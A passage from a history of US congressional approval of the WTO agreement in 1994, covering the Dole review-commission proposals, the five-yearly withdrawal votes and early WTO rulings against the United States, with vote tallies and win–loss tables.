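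On 5 October, the House approved its rules for debating the bill, according to the Clerk of the House, but did not vote on the bill itself. Hollings, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had used his right under fast track to hold the bill for up to 45 days, which ruled out a Senate vote before the election. Congressional leaders scheduled a special session for the end of November.

By then the Republicans had won both houses, but the outgoing Congress voted on the agreement. It was the first "lame duck" session in 12 years, according to the European Stars and Stripes' *Senate hands Clinton key victory* (1994). Thomas Foley, the Speaker who closed the House debate, had just lost his own seat. Opponents already complained that voters could not remove the WTO's judges, and they resented that defeated members would help approve the agreement. Even Mitch McConnell, a Republican who voted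 for the bill, told the Senate that the timing had fed public mistrust. He blamed Clinton for letting the matter drift after the signing in April.

McConnell still preferred voting at once to waiting for the new Congress because fast track would expire at the end of the year. Without its protection, he expected senators to load the bill with favours until it collapsed (Congressional Record, 1994). Hollings said the country had until July 1995 and that no industrial nation had yet adopted the agreement. But Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, told the Senate the same day that Britain, Greece and Belgium had ratified it.

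### The need for 60 votes

Fast track required only a simple majority, but the Senate's budget rules effectively raised the threshold to 60 votes. Under "pay-as-you-go", a bill that reduced federal revenue had to offset the loss with new revenue or cuts to benefit programmes. Otherwise, the Senate could consider it only if three-fifths of all senators voted to waive the rule. Congress had recently extended the period over which bills had to meet this test from five years to ten.

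Cutting tariffs meant giving up revenue. Domenici read the Congressional Budget Office's estimates into the Congressional Record. The table shows them alongside the bill's savings, which are calculated from his figures.

| Billions of dollars | First 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff revenue lost | 11.5 | 31.8 |
| Lower spending on agriculture | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Cost before other savings | 10.0 | 26.6 |
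| Tax increases and other savings in the bill | −8.3 | −14.6 |
| Added to the deficit | 1.7 | 12.0 |

The agreement's managers had expected the shortfall. In July Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, told its members that the plan was to pay for the first five years and ask for a waiver for the second five. Domenici called the increase tiny, about 0.2% of the projected deficits over five years, and urged the Senate to grant the waiver. Robert Smith, a Republican from New Hampshire who opposed the WTO, disliked the added debt and the unrelated tax measures. He reminded senators that Clinton's budget director had written in August that Congress could pass the agreement without sacrificing budget discipline.

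The waiver needed 60 votes, so the WTO's opponents could block the agreement with 41 votes against the waiver instead of 51 against the agreement itself. A senator could also cite the deficit as the reason for opposing the waiver. A simple majority seemed to favour the agreement, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government GATT Shows Progress in Congress*, but supporters could not count on 60 votes.

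### What Dole asked for and what he got

Dole would become Senate majority leader in January and might run for president in 1996. He favoured freer trade, but he was getting about 2,000 phone calls a day about the agreement, and Perot had just held a large rally against it in Wichita, in Dole's home state of Kansas. Dole said he had spent about three months working with the administration on the agreement's problems. He said repeatedly that he wanted to fix the agreement, not kill it.

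Senator Bob Dole's main demand concerned WTO dispute settlement. Horlick and Balsanek (1995), in *WTO Dispute Settlement and the Dole Commission*, report that he made his support conditional on closer congressional oversight of American participation in the WTO. The administration thought its bill already addressed concerns about sovereignty, but it considered his backing crucial and looked for wording that would satisfy him without breaching the Uruguay Round agreements. It promised to support a separate bill in 1995 to set up a commission of American judges to review WTO rulings against the United States.

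Dole did less well on his other demands:

- He wanted a cut in the capital gains tax, then 28%, and Clinton refused to endorse one, according to the Roanoke Times. Dole settled for a letter from Lloyd Bentsen, the Treasury Secretary, promising to give the idea serious consideration. He admitted that Bentsen "didn't pledge to do anything".
- The bill changed the life of an American patent from 17 years after approval to 20 years after application. An inventor who waited ten years for approval would have ten years of protection instead of 17. The White House promised not to oppose a return to the guarantee of 17 years if the next Congress wanted one.
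- Three companies were to get licences for a new kind of mobile telephone service at 85% of an average auction price. Dole tried to make them pay more and failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade Pact Wins Dole's Support* (1994).

Clinton and Dole announced the deal in the White House Rose Garden on 23 November. Dole said the commission meant that after three adverse decisions in five years, "we withdraw from the WTO". Mickey Kantor, the US Trade Representative, corrected him, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Clinton, Sen. Dole, Sen. Moynihan, Sen. Packwood* (1994). The commission's judges would first have to find that the WTO panels had acted improperly. Congress could then pass a resolution asking the president to withdraw, and the president could veto it. Even so, a week later Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon, assured the Senate that three adverse rulings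 would start an American withdrawal.

A reporter asked whether the commission was a fig leaf, since any member could already leave the WTO on six months' notice. Kantor joked that it was one of the largest fig leaves he had ever seen. Dole replied that a president of either party would be reluctant to abandon a big trade agreement, and that the commission would give Congress some responsibility for the decision. His argument had some merit, although the implementing bill already provided for a congressional vote on withdrawal every five years.

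Trade diplomats in Geneva publicly treated the deal as a US response to domestic concerns, with no consequences for the WTO. *Mixed Reactions to 'Dole Clause' on WTO* (Raghavan, 1994) reports that several diplomats from developing countries privately feared for the credibility of a rules-based system. White House officials said that most foreign governments would understand why Clinton needed the commission.

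Hollings objected to the procedure. Fast track had barred ordinary senators from amending the bill, yet as he saw it, Dole had gone to the White House and come back with amendments whose contents the rest of the Senate did not know. Dole had not technically amended the bill, because fast track also kept the commission out of it. The Senate would therefore vote on the agreement before anyone knew whether the commission would ever exist.

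### The votes

The House passed the bill on 29 November by 288 votes to 146. Republicans voted 121 to 56 in favour and Democrats 167 to 89, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 507*. Bernard Sanders of Vermont, an independent, cast the remaining vote against (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The Democratic votes in favour were 51 short of a majority, even though the party still controlled the House and the White House.

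The budget rule was a real obstacle in the Senate, where the waiver drew eight fewer votes than the bill itself. The waiver passed on 1 December by 68 votes to 32 (Voteview, *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 723*). George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, gave the party figures in the Congressional Record: 31 Republicans for and 15 against, and 37 Democrats for and 17 against. Support was almost equal in the two parties, at 67% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats. Minutes later the Senate passed the bill by 76 to 24 (Voteview, *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 724*).

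Dole may well have saved the agreement, but the White House's own estimate leaves room for it to have passed without him. Bob Packwood, the senior Republican on the Finance Committee, had predicted that it would pass overwhelmingly because of Dole. The waiver needed at least 23 Republicans, exactly half of the party's senators, and got 31. Before the vote, White House officials had estimated that Dole's support was worth between six and 12 votes, some of them from nervous Democrats who wanted political cover. Without those votes, the waiver would have had between 56 and 62 of the 60 it needed.

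Clinton signed the bill on 8 December. Clinton's *Acts Approved by the President* lists it as Public Law 103–465, the Uruguay Round Agreements Act (URAA).

### Protections for American law

The commission was still only a promise, but the URAA gave opponents several protections immediately. Senators most often quoted section 102, under which no provision of the Uruguay Round agreements "that is inconsistent with any law of the United States shall have effect". The rule also covers the application of a provision to a particular person or situation, so a WTO ruling cannot override a federal statute in an American court.

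Congress gave state laws more protection than the ban on private lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *Approval of Agreements and Related Provisions*, when a foreign government requests consultations over a state law, the USTR must notify the governor within seven days and consult the state within 30. The state may then help prepare the American defence. If the federal government later sues to have the law struck down, it must prove that the law conflicts with the WTO agreement, and the state has a right to join the case. The court may not treat the WTO's report as binding or give it any deference. State tax officials had asked Congress to keep such reports out of evidence altogether, but Congress did not do so. A law struck down in this way stays valid for the period before the final judgment, which spares a state from refunding years of taxes.

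Supporters sometimes overstated what section 102 did. Kantor said in the Rose Garden that American law would prevail in every dispute with the WTO. That was true in American courts, but other governments could still retaliate. Mitchell told the Senate that if the United States lost a case, it could offer compensation or reach some other agreement, but he did not mention retaliation.

Section 123, set out in the U.S. Code under *Dispute settlement panels and procedures*, requires the USTR to tell the relevant committees of Congress when a panel takes up a complaint against a federal or state law, who the panellists are and what issues go to appeal. After an adverse ruling, the USTR must consult the committees on whether to comply, how, and how quickly.

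An agency that wants to change a regulation because of a ruling faces more steps. The USTR must consult the committees and private-sector advisers, and the agency must publish its proposal for public comment. The committees then receive a report explaining the reasons for the change. After a further round of consultation, the new rule cannot take effect for 60 days unless the president shortens the wait in the national interest. During those 60 days the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee may vote on the change, but the agency can go ahead over their objections, and Congress would have to pass a law to stop it.

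The URAA also addressed part of the complaint about secrecy. Section 127 requires the USTR to invite public comment on each case involving the United States, publish the American arguments and ask the other government, which may refuse, to release its own.

### The Statement of Administrative Action

The administration's claim that a losing country could "do nothing" and accept retaliation came from the Statement of Administrative Action, which Clinton sent to Congress with the bill to explain how the government would carry out the agreements. Congress approved the Statement along with the agreements, and section 102 of the URAA makes it an authoritative guide for American courts interpreting the agreements or the act itself.

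But no other WTO member had approved it, and it did not bind the WTO's judges. The administration used it, for example, to record the American view that panels should avoid ruling on complex and unsettled questions of a country's domestic law. In the International Trade Administration's text, the administration also warned that ignoring this advice might undermine confidence in the system. The United States could argue for its view in Geneva, but a panel was free to reject it.

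Other American protections had the same limit. The URAA gave Congress time, information and the last word on American law, but no control over how the tribunal reasoned. If the Appellate Body interpreted an ambiguous phrase in the anti-dumping rules to forbid a long-standing American practice, Congress could leave its statute alone, and the Commerce Department could not change a regulation without consulting the committees. But the interpretation would still stand, and other countries could bring their own complaints on the same ground.

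Kantor's one assurance on this point had been that no act of the WTO could alter any substantive right or obligation of the United States. The Dispute Settlement Understanding does forbid this, but the judges themselves decide whether a ruling breaks the ban.

The United States had some influence over who the judges were. The executive branch, which represents the country in the Dispute Settlement Body, could object to candidates. Section 123 requires the president to list the Appellate Body's members in an annual report to Congress, but it gives Congress no vote on them.

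## Congress's own checks on the tribunal, from 1995: the review commission and the withdrawal votes

Bob Dole wanted American judges to review the Appellate Body's work. On 4 January 1995, three days after the WTO opened, he introduced S. 16, which Clinton had promised to support in return for Dole's backing. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, and Sander Levin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a House version, H.R. 1434, in April. It had three cosponsors from each party, according to ProPublica's *H.R.1434*. Congress passed neither bill. The only check on the tribunal it enacted was section 125 of the Uruguay Round Agreements Act, which lets Congress vote on withdrawal every five years.

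### How the commission would have worked

The U.S. House of Representatives' *WTO Dispute Settlement Review Commission Act* (H.R. 1434, 1995) matched the Senate bill on the main points. The president would appoint five federal appeals court judges to the commission after consulting the leaders of both parties in Congress and on the two trade committees. The commission would review every adopted ruling adverse to the United States in a case brought by another country. A ruling would count as adverse if it found any American law or regulation in breach, even if the United States won on every other point. The commission would review other rulings only if the USTR asked.

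The judges could hold hearings, take comments from the public and read the confidential papers in the case. Within 120 days of the ruling's adoption, they had to answer four questions about the panel or the Appellate Body:

- Did it exceed its authority or its terms of reference, meaning the matters it had been asked to decide?
- Did it add to the obligations of the United States or diminish its rights?
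- Did it act arbitrarily or capriciously, engage in misconduct, or demonstrably depart from the required procedures?
- Did it depart from the proper standard of review, including the rule that panels in dumping cases must accept a national authority's interpretation if the text permits it?

If the judges answered yes to any of these, they also had to decide whether the fault had materially affected the outcome.

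After one adverse finding, any member of Congress could introduce a resolution directing the USTR to renegotiate the WTO's dispute procedures. A committee could hold the resolution for no more than 45 days. Both houses had to pass it within 90 days of receiving the finding, not counting longer recesses. The president could veto it.

Three findings by the commission in five years would allow a resolution on withdrawal, a rule Dole called "three strikes and we're out". The resolution would order more negotiations and set a deadline, and Congress's approval of the WTO would lapse only if the USTR failed to certify a satisfactory solution by then. A president who wanted to stay in the WTO could veto the resolution or have the USTR certify a modest reform as satisfactory.

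The remedy for a single finding had a weakness that the bill's supporters did not discuss. The remedy covered only the rules of procedure in the Dispute Settlement Understanding, so if the Appellate Body had misread the anti-dumping agreement, the misreading would stand. Any change also required the consensus of other governments, including the one that had just won the case.

### The hearing of 10 May 1995

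*World Trade Organization (WTO) Dispute Settlement Review Commission Act* (1996) is the record of the Senate Finance Committee's hearing on the bill, at which six witnesses testified. Dole argued that because rulings now had "real teeth", the people who made them had to be completely impartial, and the commission would remind them that Americans were watching. Bob Packwood, the committee's chairman, was more interested in the commission's effect on Americans. He said that when the United States lost a case, senators heard from the industry that felt wronged and seldom from the winners abroad. He expected the commission to find that most defeats were fair, which would help supporters of trade answer the complaints.

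The steel and semiconductor industries wanted to protect American anti-dumping law and Section 301. Curtis Barnette, the head of Bethlehem Steel, and George Scalise, speaking for the chip makers, feared that foreign governments would use the WTO to weaken these laws. Scalise said the laws had saved his industry from extinction in the 1980s, when Japanese firms sold memory chips at about a third of their cost. A commission that usually agreed with the WTO would have pleased Packwood but done little for an industry whose protection the WTO had just ruled illegal.

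Alan Wolff, a former deputy USTR, gave the best reason for having a check. He said the new system had "no checks and balances". If a panel made a mistake and the Appellate Body didn't correct it, WTO members could hardly ever do so. He cited a 1990 GATT panel on Swedish stainless steel that, in his view, had invented a requirement about who could ask for an anti-dumping investigation. Wolff thought the negotiators had gone too far in replacing negotiation with litigation. The commission could have told Congress that a ruling was wrong but, unlike the GATT veto, could not have blocked it.

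Alan Holmer, another former deputy USTR, said his first reaction to the deal between Dole and the administration had been "what a dumb idea". He changed his mind when he considered that, after a defeat, the losing industry would come to Congress with all sorts of reasons why the result was horrible. Senators would now have an independent opinion to weigh against those complaints.

Holmer wanted the judges to defer to WTO panels, object only to something egregious, and apply the rules that governments had negotiated in Geneva, not a version rewritten by the steel industry or Congress. He thought the bill already departed from those rules by assuming that the anti-dumping agreement's lenient standard for reviewing national decisions also covered duties against subsidies. Governments disagreed about whether it did, and they could easily dismiss a finding based on a rule they had not accepted.

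#### Judges and the Constitution

The main opposition came from judges. Stanley Harris, a federal trial judge, spoke for the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts. He opposed putting serving judges on the commission, though he did not object to the bill's aims. The appeals courts had 179 judgeships, 16 of them vacant, and appeals per judgeship had risen from about 130 in 1970 to 292 in 1994. Few of the judges knew any trade law. Harris thought that even if there were only one or two cases a year, each would take the full 120 days.

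Dole expected two or three cases a year and did not see how they could make a full-time job. Harris suggested retired judges or private experts instead. Packwood worried about a panel of 85-year-olds, and other witnesses said private trade lawyers would have conflicts of interest.

Harris also doubted that the commission was constitutional. Article III of the Constitution gives federal judges the power to decide cases and controversies, but the commission would only review another tribunal's work and report to Congress. Senator Charles Grassley pointed to *Mistretta v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court had allowed judges to serve on the commission that writes federal sentencing guidelines. Harris replied that the Court had thought the question close, although it voted 8 to 1. The decision depended on the sentencing commission being part of the judicial branch. He could not say where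 the trade commission would belong, except somewhere between the executive and Congress.

*Mistretta* did not settle the matter, but the objection was serious because the commission's value depended on its members. Retired judges would have avoided most of the legal problem, but supporters wanted serving judges because the public would trust them. A long lawsuit over whether they could serve would have damaged that trust.

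#### Would the commission lead to withdrawal?

Bill Bradley, a New Jersey Democrat, thought the commission would make Americans expect the United States to leave the WTO. "We are going to pull out," he told the witnesses. "That is the message it sends." On the day of the hearing, the administration was preparing to take Japan to the WTO over its car market and considering tariffs on Japanese luxury cars. Bradley feared that a defeat in this dispute, in the middle of a presidential election, would become the first test of whether the WTO served American interests.

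Wolff answered that the commission would not review a failed American complaint. If Japan challenged the American tariffs and won, he said, the judges would need about three and a half minutes to agree that the United States had broken its promises. His reply was fair on the bill's legal effect, but Bradley was worried about politics. Under the bill, the public would have learned to count American defeats towards a possible withdrawal from the WTO.

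Packwood asked Barnette whether Germany and Argentina would set up their own commissions, and Barnette said he hoped not. Dole gave a more consistent answer in a 2000 Washington Post article, saying the United States should welcome foreign copies because more scrutiny would improve the WTO. He did not explain what would happen when national commissions disagreed. If American judges faulted a ruling for adding an obligation and Brazilian judges approved the same ruling, each government would have an official reason to hold its position in a dispute that the WTO ruling was supposed to end.

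### Why Congress never passed it

In the summer of 1995, Horlick and Balsanek expected Congress to approve the bill after some changes. The president's advisory committee on trade policy supported it, and even Harris objected only to the choice of members. The main section that needed rewriting gave American companies a right to take part in WTO hearings alongside government lawyers. Holmer and the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies, opposed this because they thought the United States had to speak with one voice. Dole offered to let the USTR decide.

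The bill then stalled. The Senate Finance Committee's *Legislative Calendar* (1997) does not list S. 16 among the bills on which the Senate or the committee acted in 1995 and 1996. By November 1995 Dole was complaining in the Senate that the administration supported his bill but had been silent about it and given "no cooperation" in passing it (Congressional Record, 1995). He wanted the commission in place before the WTO issued its first decisions.

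Dole then tried to bypass the committee by introducing a new version, S. 1438, which went straight onto the Senate's calendar on 4 December 1995. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Calendars, Final* shows that it was still there when that Congress ended. Dole had resigned from the Senate in June 1996 to run for president.

In his 2000 article, Dole claimed that the bill would have passed overwhelmingly but for "procedural maneuverings" by people who wanted to kill the WTO, whom he did not name. His explanation is plausible, since opponents of the WTO had little reason to want a commission that might declare WTO rulings fair. The bill also lacked fast-track protection. But neither point explains why the Finance Committee, which had a sympathetic chairman until Packwood resigned in autumn 1995, did not send the bill to the floor.

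The order of events in 1994 probably mattered more. Once the agreement had passed, neither the White House nor most of Congress needed the commission. Senator Frank Murkowski of Alaska told the May hearing that he would not have voted for the WTO without the assurances in S. 16, but he could not take back his vote when they failed to become law.

### The revivals

Dole revived his idea of a review commission in 2000, when Congress was debating permanent normal trade relations with China. He suggested that it might win over undecided members, as it had in 1994. Levin was already proposing a similar commission for China alone. On 21 June Benjamin Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, introduced H.R. 4706, which applied to all WTO members. Cardin said that "unfounded interpretations" of trade law had led to rulings that hurt American workers, according to a Bureau of National Affairs report republished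 by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP).

That report describes Cardin's bill as almost a word-for-word revival of Dole's, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *WTO Dispute Settlement Review Commission Act* (2000) shows some important changes, several of which answered criticisms from 1995.

| | H.R. 1434 (1995) | H.R. 4706 (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for a finding | Not stated; three judges made a quorum | Three of the five judges |
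| Rulings reviewed only if the USTR asked | Any other adopted ruling | Rulings that rejected an American complaint |
| Cases named in the standard-of-review test | Dumping, subsidy and other unfair trade cases | Dumping cases |
| After one finding | Congress could direct the USTR to renegotiate dispute procedures | Congress could call on the president to renegotiate the provision at issue |
| After three findings in five years | Congress could order talks, and withdraw if they failed | Congress could withdraw, citing the failure of talks |
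| Private companies | Right to take part in WTO cases on the American side | No provision |

Cardin's version at least directed the first negotiation at the agreement in dispute, so if the Appellate Body had misread the anti-dumping agreement, the president could try to change that agreement. Cardin's withdrawal resolution was stricter than Dole's because it gave the USTR no last chance to certify a solution.

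By this time the Clinton administration opposed the review commission it had promised to support. Susan Esserman, the deputy USTR, told a House committee on 8 June 2000 that the results of the first five years made the commission unnecessary. Charlene Barshefsky, the USTR, set out those results twelve days later, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO* (2000). The United States had brought 53 cases and had won or favourably settled 25 of the 28 that had ended. Other members had brought 39 complaints against it, but only eight had been fully litigated, and the United States had lost on some point in seven. She said most of the changes it had to make were minor.

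Seven adverse rulings in about five and a half years would have given the commission little more than one case a year. Dole had been right about the workload, and Harris's fear of a nearly full-time job looks exaggerated for that period. But Barshefsky's figures did not refute Wolff's argument, because a country can win most of its cases and still face a wrong ruling that nobody can correct. The good early record also made it a good time to set up the commission, since its first reports would probably have been favourable and few people would have seen it as revenge.

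Congress became less satisfied over the next few years, especially with rulings on trade remedies. In August 2002 it instructed the administration to raise the problem in WTO negotiations (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Senators introduced two more commission bills in 2003, S. 676 on 20 March and S. 1258 on 12 June (Congressional Record index, *World Trade Organization Dispute Settlement Review Commission*). S. 1258 also sought to improve how the United States argued its cases. The House had its own bill, H.R. 2365. In 2007 Max Baucus of Montana included a commission in a broader trade enforcement bill. None of these bills became law.

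Congress did not need a commission to question the USTR about WTO rulings, because the Finance Committee could hold hearings whenever it liked. At the June 2000 hearing, Baucus regretted that the committee had not held them frequently, and he thought this was one reason the United States was not doing better in disputes.

### A vote on withdrawal every five years

Section 125, titled *Review of participation in WTO* in the U.S. Code, applies regardless of any ruling. Every five years, the administration's annual report on the WTO must analyse the costs and benefits of membership and the value of staying. Any member of either house may then introduce a joint resolution, whose one-sentence text is fixed, to withdraw Congress's approval of the WTO agreement.

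The resolution follows much the same timetable as the commission's resolutions would have. If the committee does not act within 45 days, the resolution goes to the calendar anyway. Both houses must pass it within 90 days of receiving the report, again not counting longer recesses. Overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds majority in each house.

Section 125 made it harder for committee chairmen to prevent a vote on WTO membership, though Congress could already pass a law against membership at any time. A resolution under the section would end Congress's approval, but the section does not specify who would give the WTO the required six months' notice. Holmer warned in 1995 that the Constitution might give the president the decision to leave, although Congress could refuse to pay for membership or repeal the laws that carried out the agreements.

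The House first voted on such a resolution in June 2000, the same week Cardin introduced his bill. Ron Paul, a Texas Republican who wanted a much smaller federal government, sponsored it, and the House rejected it by 363 votes to 56. In June 2005 the House rejected another, sponsored by Bernard Sanders, by 338 to 86. The two sponsors came from opposite ends of the political spectrum, as the WTO's opponents had in 1994. Support for leaving rose from 13% of those voting to 20%, still far short of a majority and of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

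In May 2020, when the Appellate Body had been unable to hear appeals for five months, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a withdrawal resolution. Two House Democrats, Peter DeFazio and Frank Pallone, introduced another. Neither reached a vote. A 2025 attempt also failed to become law, and the United States remains a WTO member.

These results are a poor guide to what Congress thought of the Appellate Body, since even critics such as Cardin thought withdrawal too drastic. Members who voted to leave could protest at little risk because they knew the resolution would fail. Under Section 125, members could not vote to stay in the WTO while objecting that its judges had gone too far.

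### A ruling before the commission

An invented example shows how the commission might have filled this gap. Suppose a trade agreement requires officials investigating dumping to give exporters "adequate time" to answer their questions. The Commerce Department allows 20 days. A Brazilian steelmaker misses the deadline, so the department relies on figures from the steelmaker's American competitors and imposes a high duty. Brazil brings a case, and the Appellate Body decides that adequate time means at least 30 days, so the duty is illegal. Its decision takes 150 days, although the limit is 90.

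The American judges would first consider whether the Appellate Body had the authority to rule on the deadline. It did, because Brazil had complained about the deadline. It would have exceeded its authority if it had also ruled against another American rule that Brazil had never mentioned.

The judges would next look for arbitrary conduct, misconduct or a breach of procedure. The Appellate Body gave reasons and treated both sides alike, but it missed its deadline by 60 days. The judges might well call the delay a demonstrable departure from procedure. It would not count as a strike, though, because a ruling on time would have had the same outcome.

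It is harder to say whether the ruling added to American obligations. The agreement does not specify a number of days. The United States would say that the Appellate Body had invented a 30-day rule, and Brazil would say that it had explained what "adequate" meant. The judges could not choose between these views without interpreting the agreement themselves. Holmer had hoped they would avoid this kind of fresh review, but Harris had warned in a written statement to the Senate Finance Committee that the bill in effect required it.

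The standard of review would probably decide the matter. Because this is a dumping case, the Appellate Body should have accepted the American interpretation if the text permitted it. Federal judges in the 1990s were used to a similar rule, since they normally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They might easily conclude that both 20 and 30 days could be adequate. The Appellate Body, using the rules for interpreting treaties, had found only one correct meaning. If it had accepted 20 days, the duty would have survived, so the error affected the outcome and the commission would report a strike.

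The two sets of judges in this example read a vague phrase differently because they had different professional habits, not because anyone acted in bad faith. Strikes would therefore have been most likely in trade remedy cases, where the special standard applied and American industries cared most about the result. The later dispute over zeroing, a method of calculating dumping, involved a similar disagreement.

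Brazil could still retaliate if the United States kept the duty. Congress could ask for a clearer rule, but Brazil could refuse to agree to one.

#### Discipline, legitimacy or a break

The commission might have made WTO judges somewhat more careful. Its five American judges would have identified in a written opinion exactly where the Appellate Body's reasoning had failed, which senators' speeches seldom do. But the threat behind the opinion was weak. Wolff noted that panellists were temporary and might serve only once, so many of them would have little reason to fear it. The House votes of 2000 and 2005 also showed officials in Geneva that Congress was not close to withdrawing from the WTO.

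Any pressure would also have been one-sided, because the commission would have counted mistakes against the United States and ignored mistakes in its favour. A panel that wanted to avoid trouble could have ruled for the Americans. Jerry Junkins, the head of Texas Instruments, suggested a partial remedy at the 1995 hearing. He wanted the USTR to report to the commission on every WTO ruling, including American victories and disputes between other countries.

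Packwood's hope of reassuring the public was more realistic. Most early defeats did not require large changes, and five federal judges would probably have found nothing seriously wrong with many of the rulings. A president who wanted to comply could then have told Congress that American judges had examined the ruling and found it fair. That might have kept some anger from building up.

The commission could have done harm in trade remedy disputes. If it had found several times that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, and several attempts to negotiate a correction had failed, a president would have found it harder to defend compliance. Formal withdrawal would still have been unlikely, because it required an act of Congress and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. But the president could block appointments to the Appellate Body without asking Congress,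 and could have cited the commission's reports to justify doing so.

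## Rulings against the United States, 1996–2016

In April 1996 the United States lost the first case to reach the Appellate Body, which ruled that an American clean-air regulation discriminated against gasoline from Venezuela and Brazil. Ralph Nader had predicted such a ruling in 1994. By 2016 the United States had also lost cases over sea turtles, corporate taxes, farm subsidies and meat labels. But most of its defeats concerned trade remedies, and those defeats did the most to turn Washington against the Appellate Body.

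### The win–loss record

By September 2021 the United States had won 53 and lost four of the complaints it took to a ruling, according to USTR's *Snapshot of WTO Cases Involving the United States* (2021). As the respondent, it had won 21 cases and lost 63. USTR scores each case by its "core" issues, which leaves room for judgment. It counts the original ruling on online gambling as an American win, although Antigua and Barbuda later obtained the right to retaliate in that dispute.

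The trade analyst Simon Lester used a simpler test in *U.S. "Wins" and "Losses" in WTO Disputes* (2020), counting the cases in which the complainant proved at least one violation that no exception excused. Nader's group, Public Citizen (2019), made its own count and declared the matter settled.

| Count | What it measures | United States as complainant | United States as respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
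| USTR, to September 2021 | Result on the core issues | Won 53 of 57 (93%) | Lost 63 of 84 (75%) |
| Lester, to March 2020 | At least one violation proved | 51 of 56 (91%) | 72 of 84 (86%) |
| Public Citizen, to 2019 | Wins for the complainant | 43 wins | 71 of 79 (90%) |

Like other members, the United States lost most of the cases brought against it. Complainants won 89% of all cases by Lester's test. Kucik found in *The Crisis in Geneva* that the United States lost 89% of the cases against it, while the average member lost 92%.

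President Trump said in October 2017 that the United States lost almost all its WTO lawsuits because it had fewer judges than other countries. FactCheck.org rated this false in *Trump Wrong About WTO Record* (2017). Lester told its reporters that governments do not bring complaints unless they are "pretty sure they will win". Governments also settle about two-thirds of disputes before a panel rules, so the disputes that panels decide are not a representative sample.

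For the same reason, win rates cannot show whether the judges were fair. If the judges had begun to favour complainants, governments would have noticed and started bringing weaker cases, while respondents would have settled more of the cases they now expected to lose. Complainants might still have won about 90% of the time.

A case can also contain dozens of claims that differ greatly in importance. Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste (2020), in *Informing WTO Reform*, counted claims instead of cases and found that complainants from most groups of countries won roughly two-thirds of their claims. They doubt that outsiders can tell who really won. When the United States won a case over Mexican telephone charges, for example, the Mexican government may have welcomed an excuse to make its dominant phone company cut prices.

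Of the 63 American losses on the USTR's list, 38 concerned anti-dumping duties, countervailing duties on subsidised goods, or safeguards, which are temporary limits on surging imports. Rufus Yerxa, who had told the Senate in 1994 that compliance was optional, told FactCheck.org that most of the losses came from the American refusal to change one anti-dumping method, known as zeroing. Yerxa exaggerated, since only 11 of the 63 entries mention zeroing, although it also figured in several others.

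### Changes the president could make alone

The gasoline case arose because the Clean Air Act required gasoline to be no dirtier than it had been in 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency let American refiners use their own 1990 records as the baseline but held most foreign refiners to a fixed standard. The Appellate Body accepted that the rule helped to conserve clean air, a purpose the GATT's exceptions allow. It still ruled against the United States because American officials had not seriously tried to work with foreign governments to check foreign refiners' records. In 1997 the agency let foreign refiners apply for their own baselines, and the clean-air standard stayed in place.

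The shrimp–turtle case more directly tested the fears raised by the GATT's tuna rulings. A 1989 law banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from drowning in shrimp nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In 1998 the Appellate Body broke with the tuna panels and accepted that a country could restrict imports because of how they were caught, but it objected to how the State Department had applied the law. The department had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but not with the Asian exporters, and it rejected shrimp from boats with turtle-safe nets if their country had no approved programme.

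The department offered negotiations and loosened its guidelines. Malaysia complained again, but in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised policy, so Congress never had to change the law. In these early cases the judges read the environmental exceptions more generously than Nader had expected. *World Trade Organization*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that WTO cases had had a minimal effect on American laws and regulations in the first five years.

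The states' fears also mostly did not come true. The European Union and Japan challenged a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business in Burma, but the Supreme Court struck it down under US law in 2000 before a panel could rule. The United States later won a case over Washington State's tax breaks for aircraft makers. India won a panel ruling in 2019 against several states' support for renewable energy, and the United States appealed.

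In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on steel imports for three years, and eight WTO members challenged them. The Appellate Body ruled in November 2003 that the tariffs violated WTO rules, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, saying they had achieved their purpose. They had protected the American steel industry for about 20 months, and no foreign steelmaker received compensation.

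### Changes that needed Congress

In other cases the violation was in a statute. American exporters had long reduced their taxes by routing sales through offshore subsidiaries called foreign sales corporations. The European Union challenged this tax break, and in 2000 the Appellate Body found that it was an illegal export subsidy. Jackson predicted that year that getting the United States to comply would be hard. Congress replaced the scheme with a similar one, which was also ruled illegal in 2002, and arbitrators allowed the European Union to retaliate by about $4 billion a year. The European Union began raising tariffs in March 2004. Congress repealed the second scheme that October but let some companies keep their benefits for a time. After a third ruling against the United States, Congress ended most of those benefits in 2006.

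The Byrd Amendment of 2000 was named after Robert Byrd, who had opposed the WTO in 1994. It gave the money from anti-dumping and countervailing duties to the American companies that had requested the duties, so a company could benefit from both the tariff and the payment. Eleven WTO members complained, and the United States lost in January 2003. Eight of the complainants won the right to retaliate. Congress repealed the law in February 2006 but allowed payments to continue from duties on goods that arrived before October 2007.

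Nader's prediction came closest to being right in the dispute over country-of-origin labelling. Congress had required shops to tell customers where the animals used for their meat came from. Canada and Mexico argued that the rule pushed American slaughterhouses to stop using foreign cattle and pigs, because keeping them separate cost money. In 2012 the Appellate Body agreed. According to *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021), the judges accepted that informing consumers was a legitimate aim. But they found the rule discriminatory because it placed a disproportionate burden on companies, which had to record every stage of an animal's life even though little of this information reached the label.

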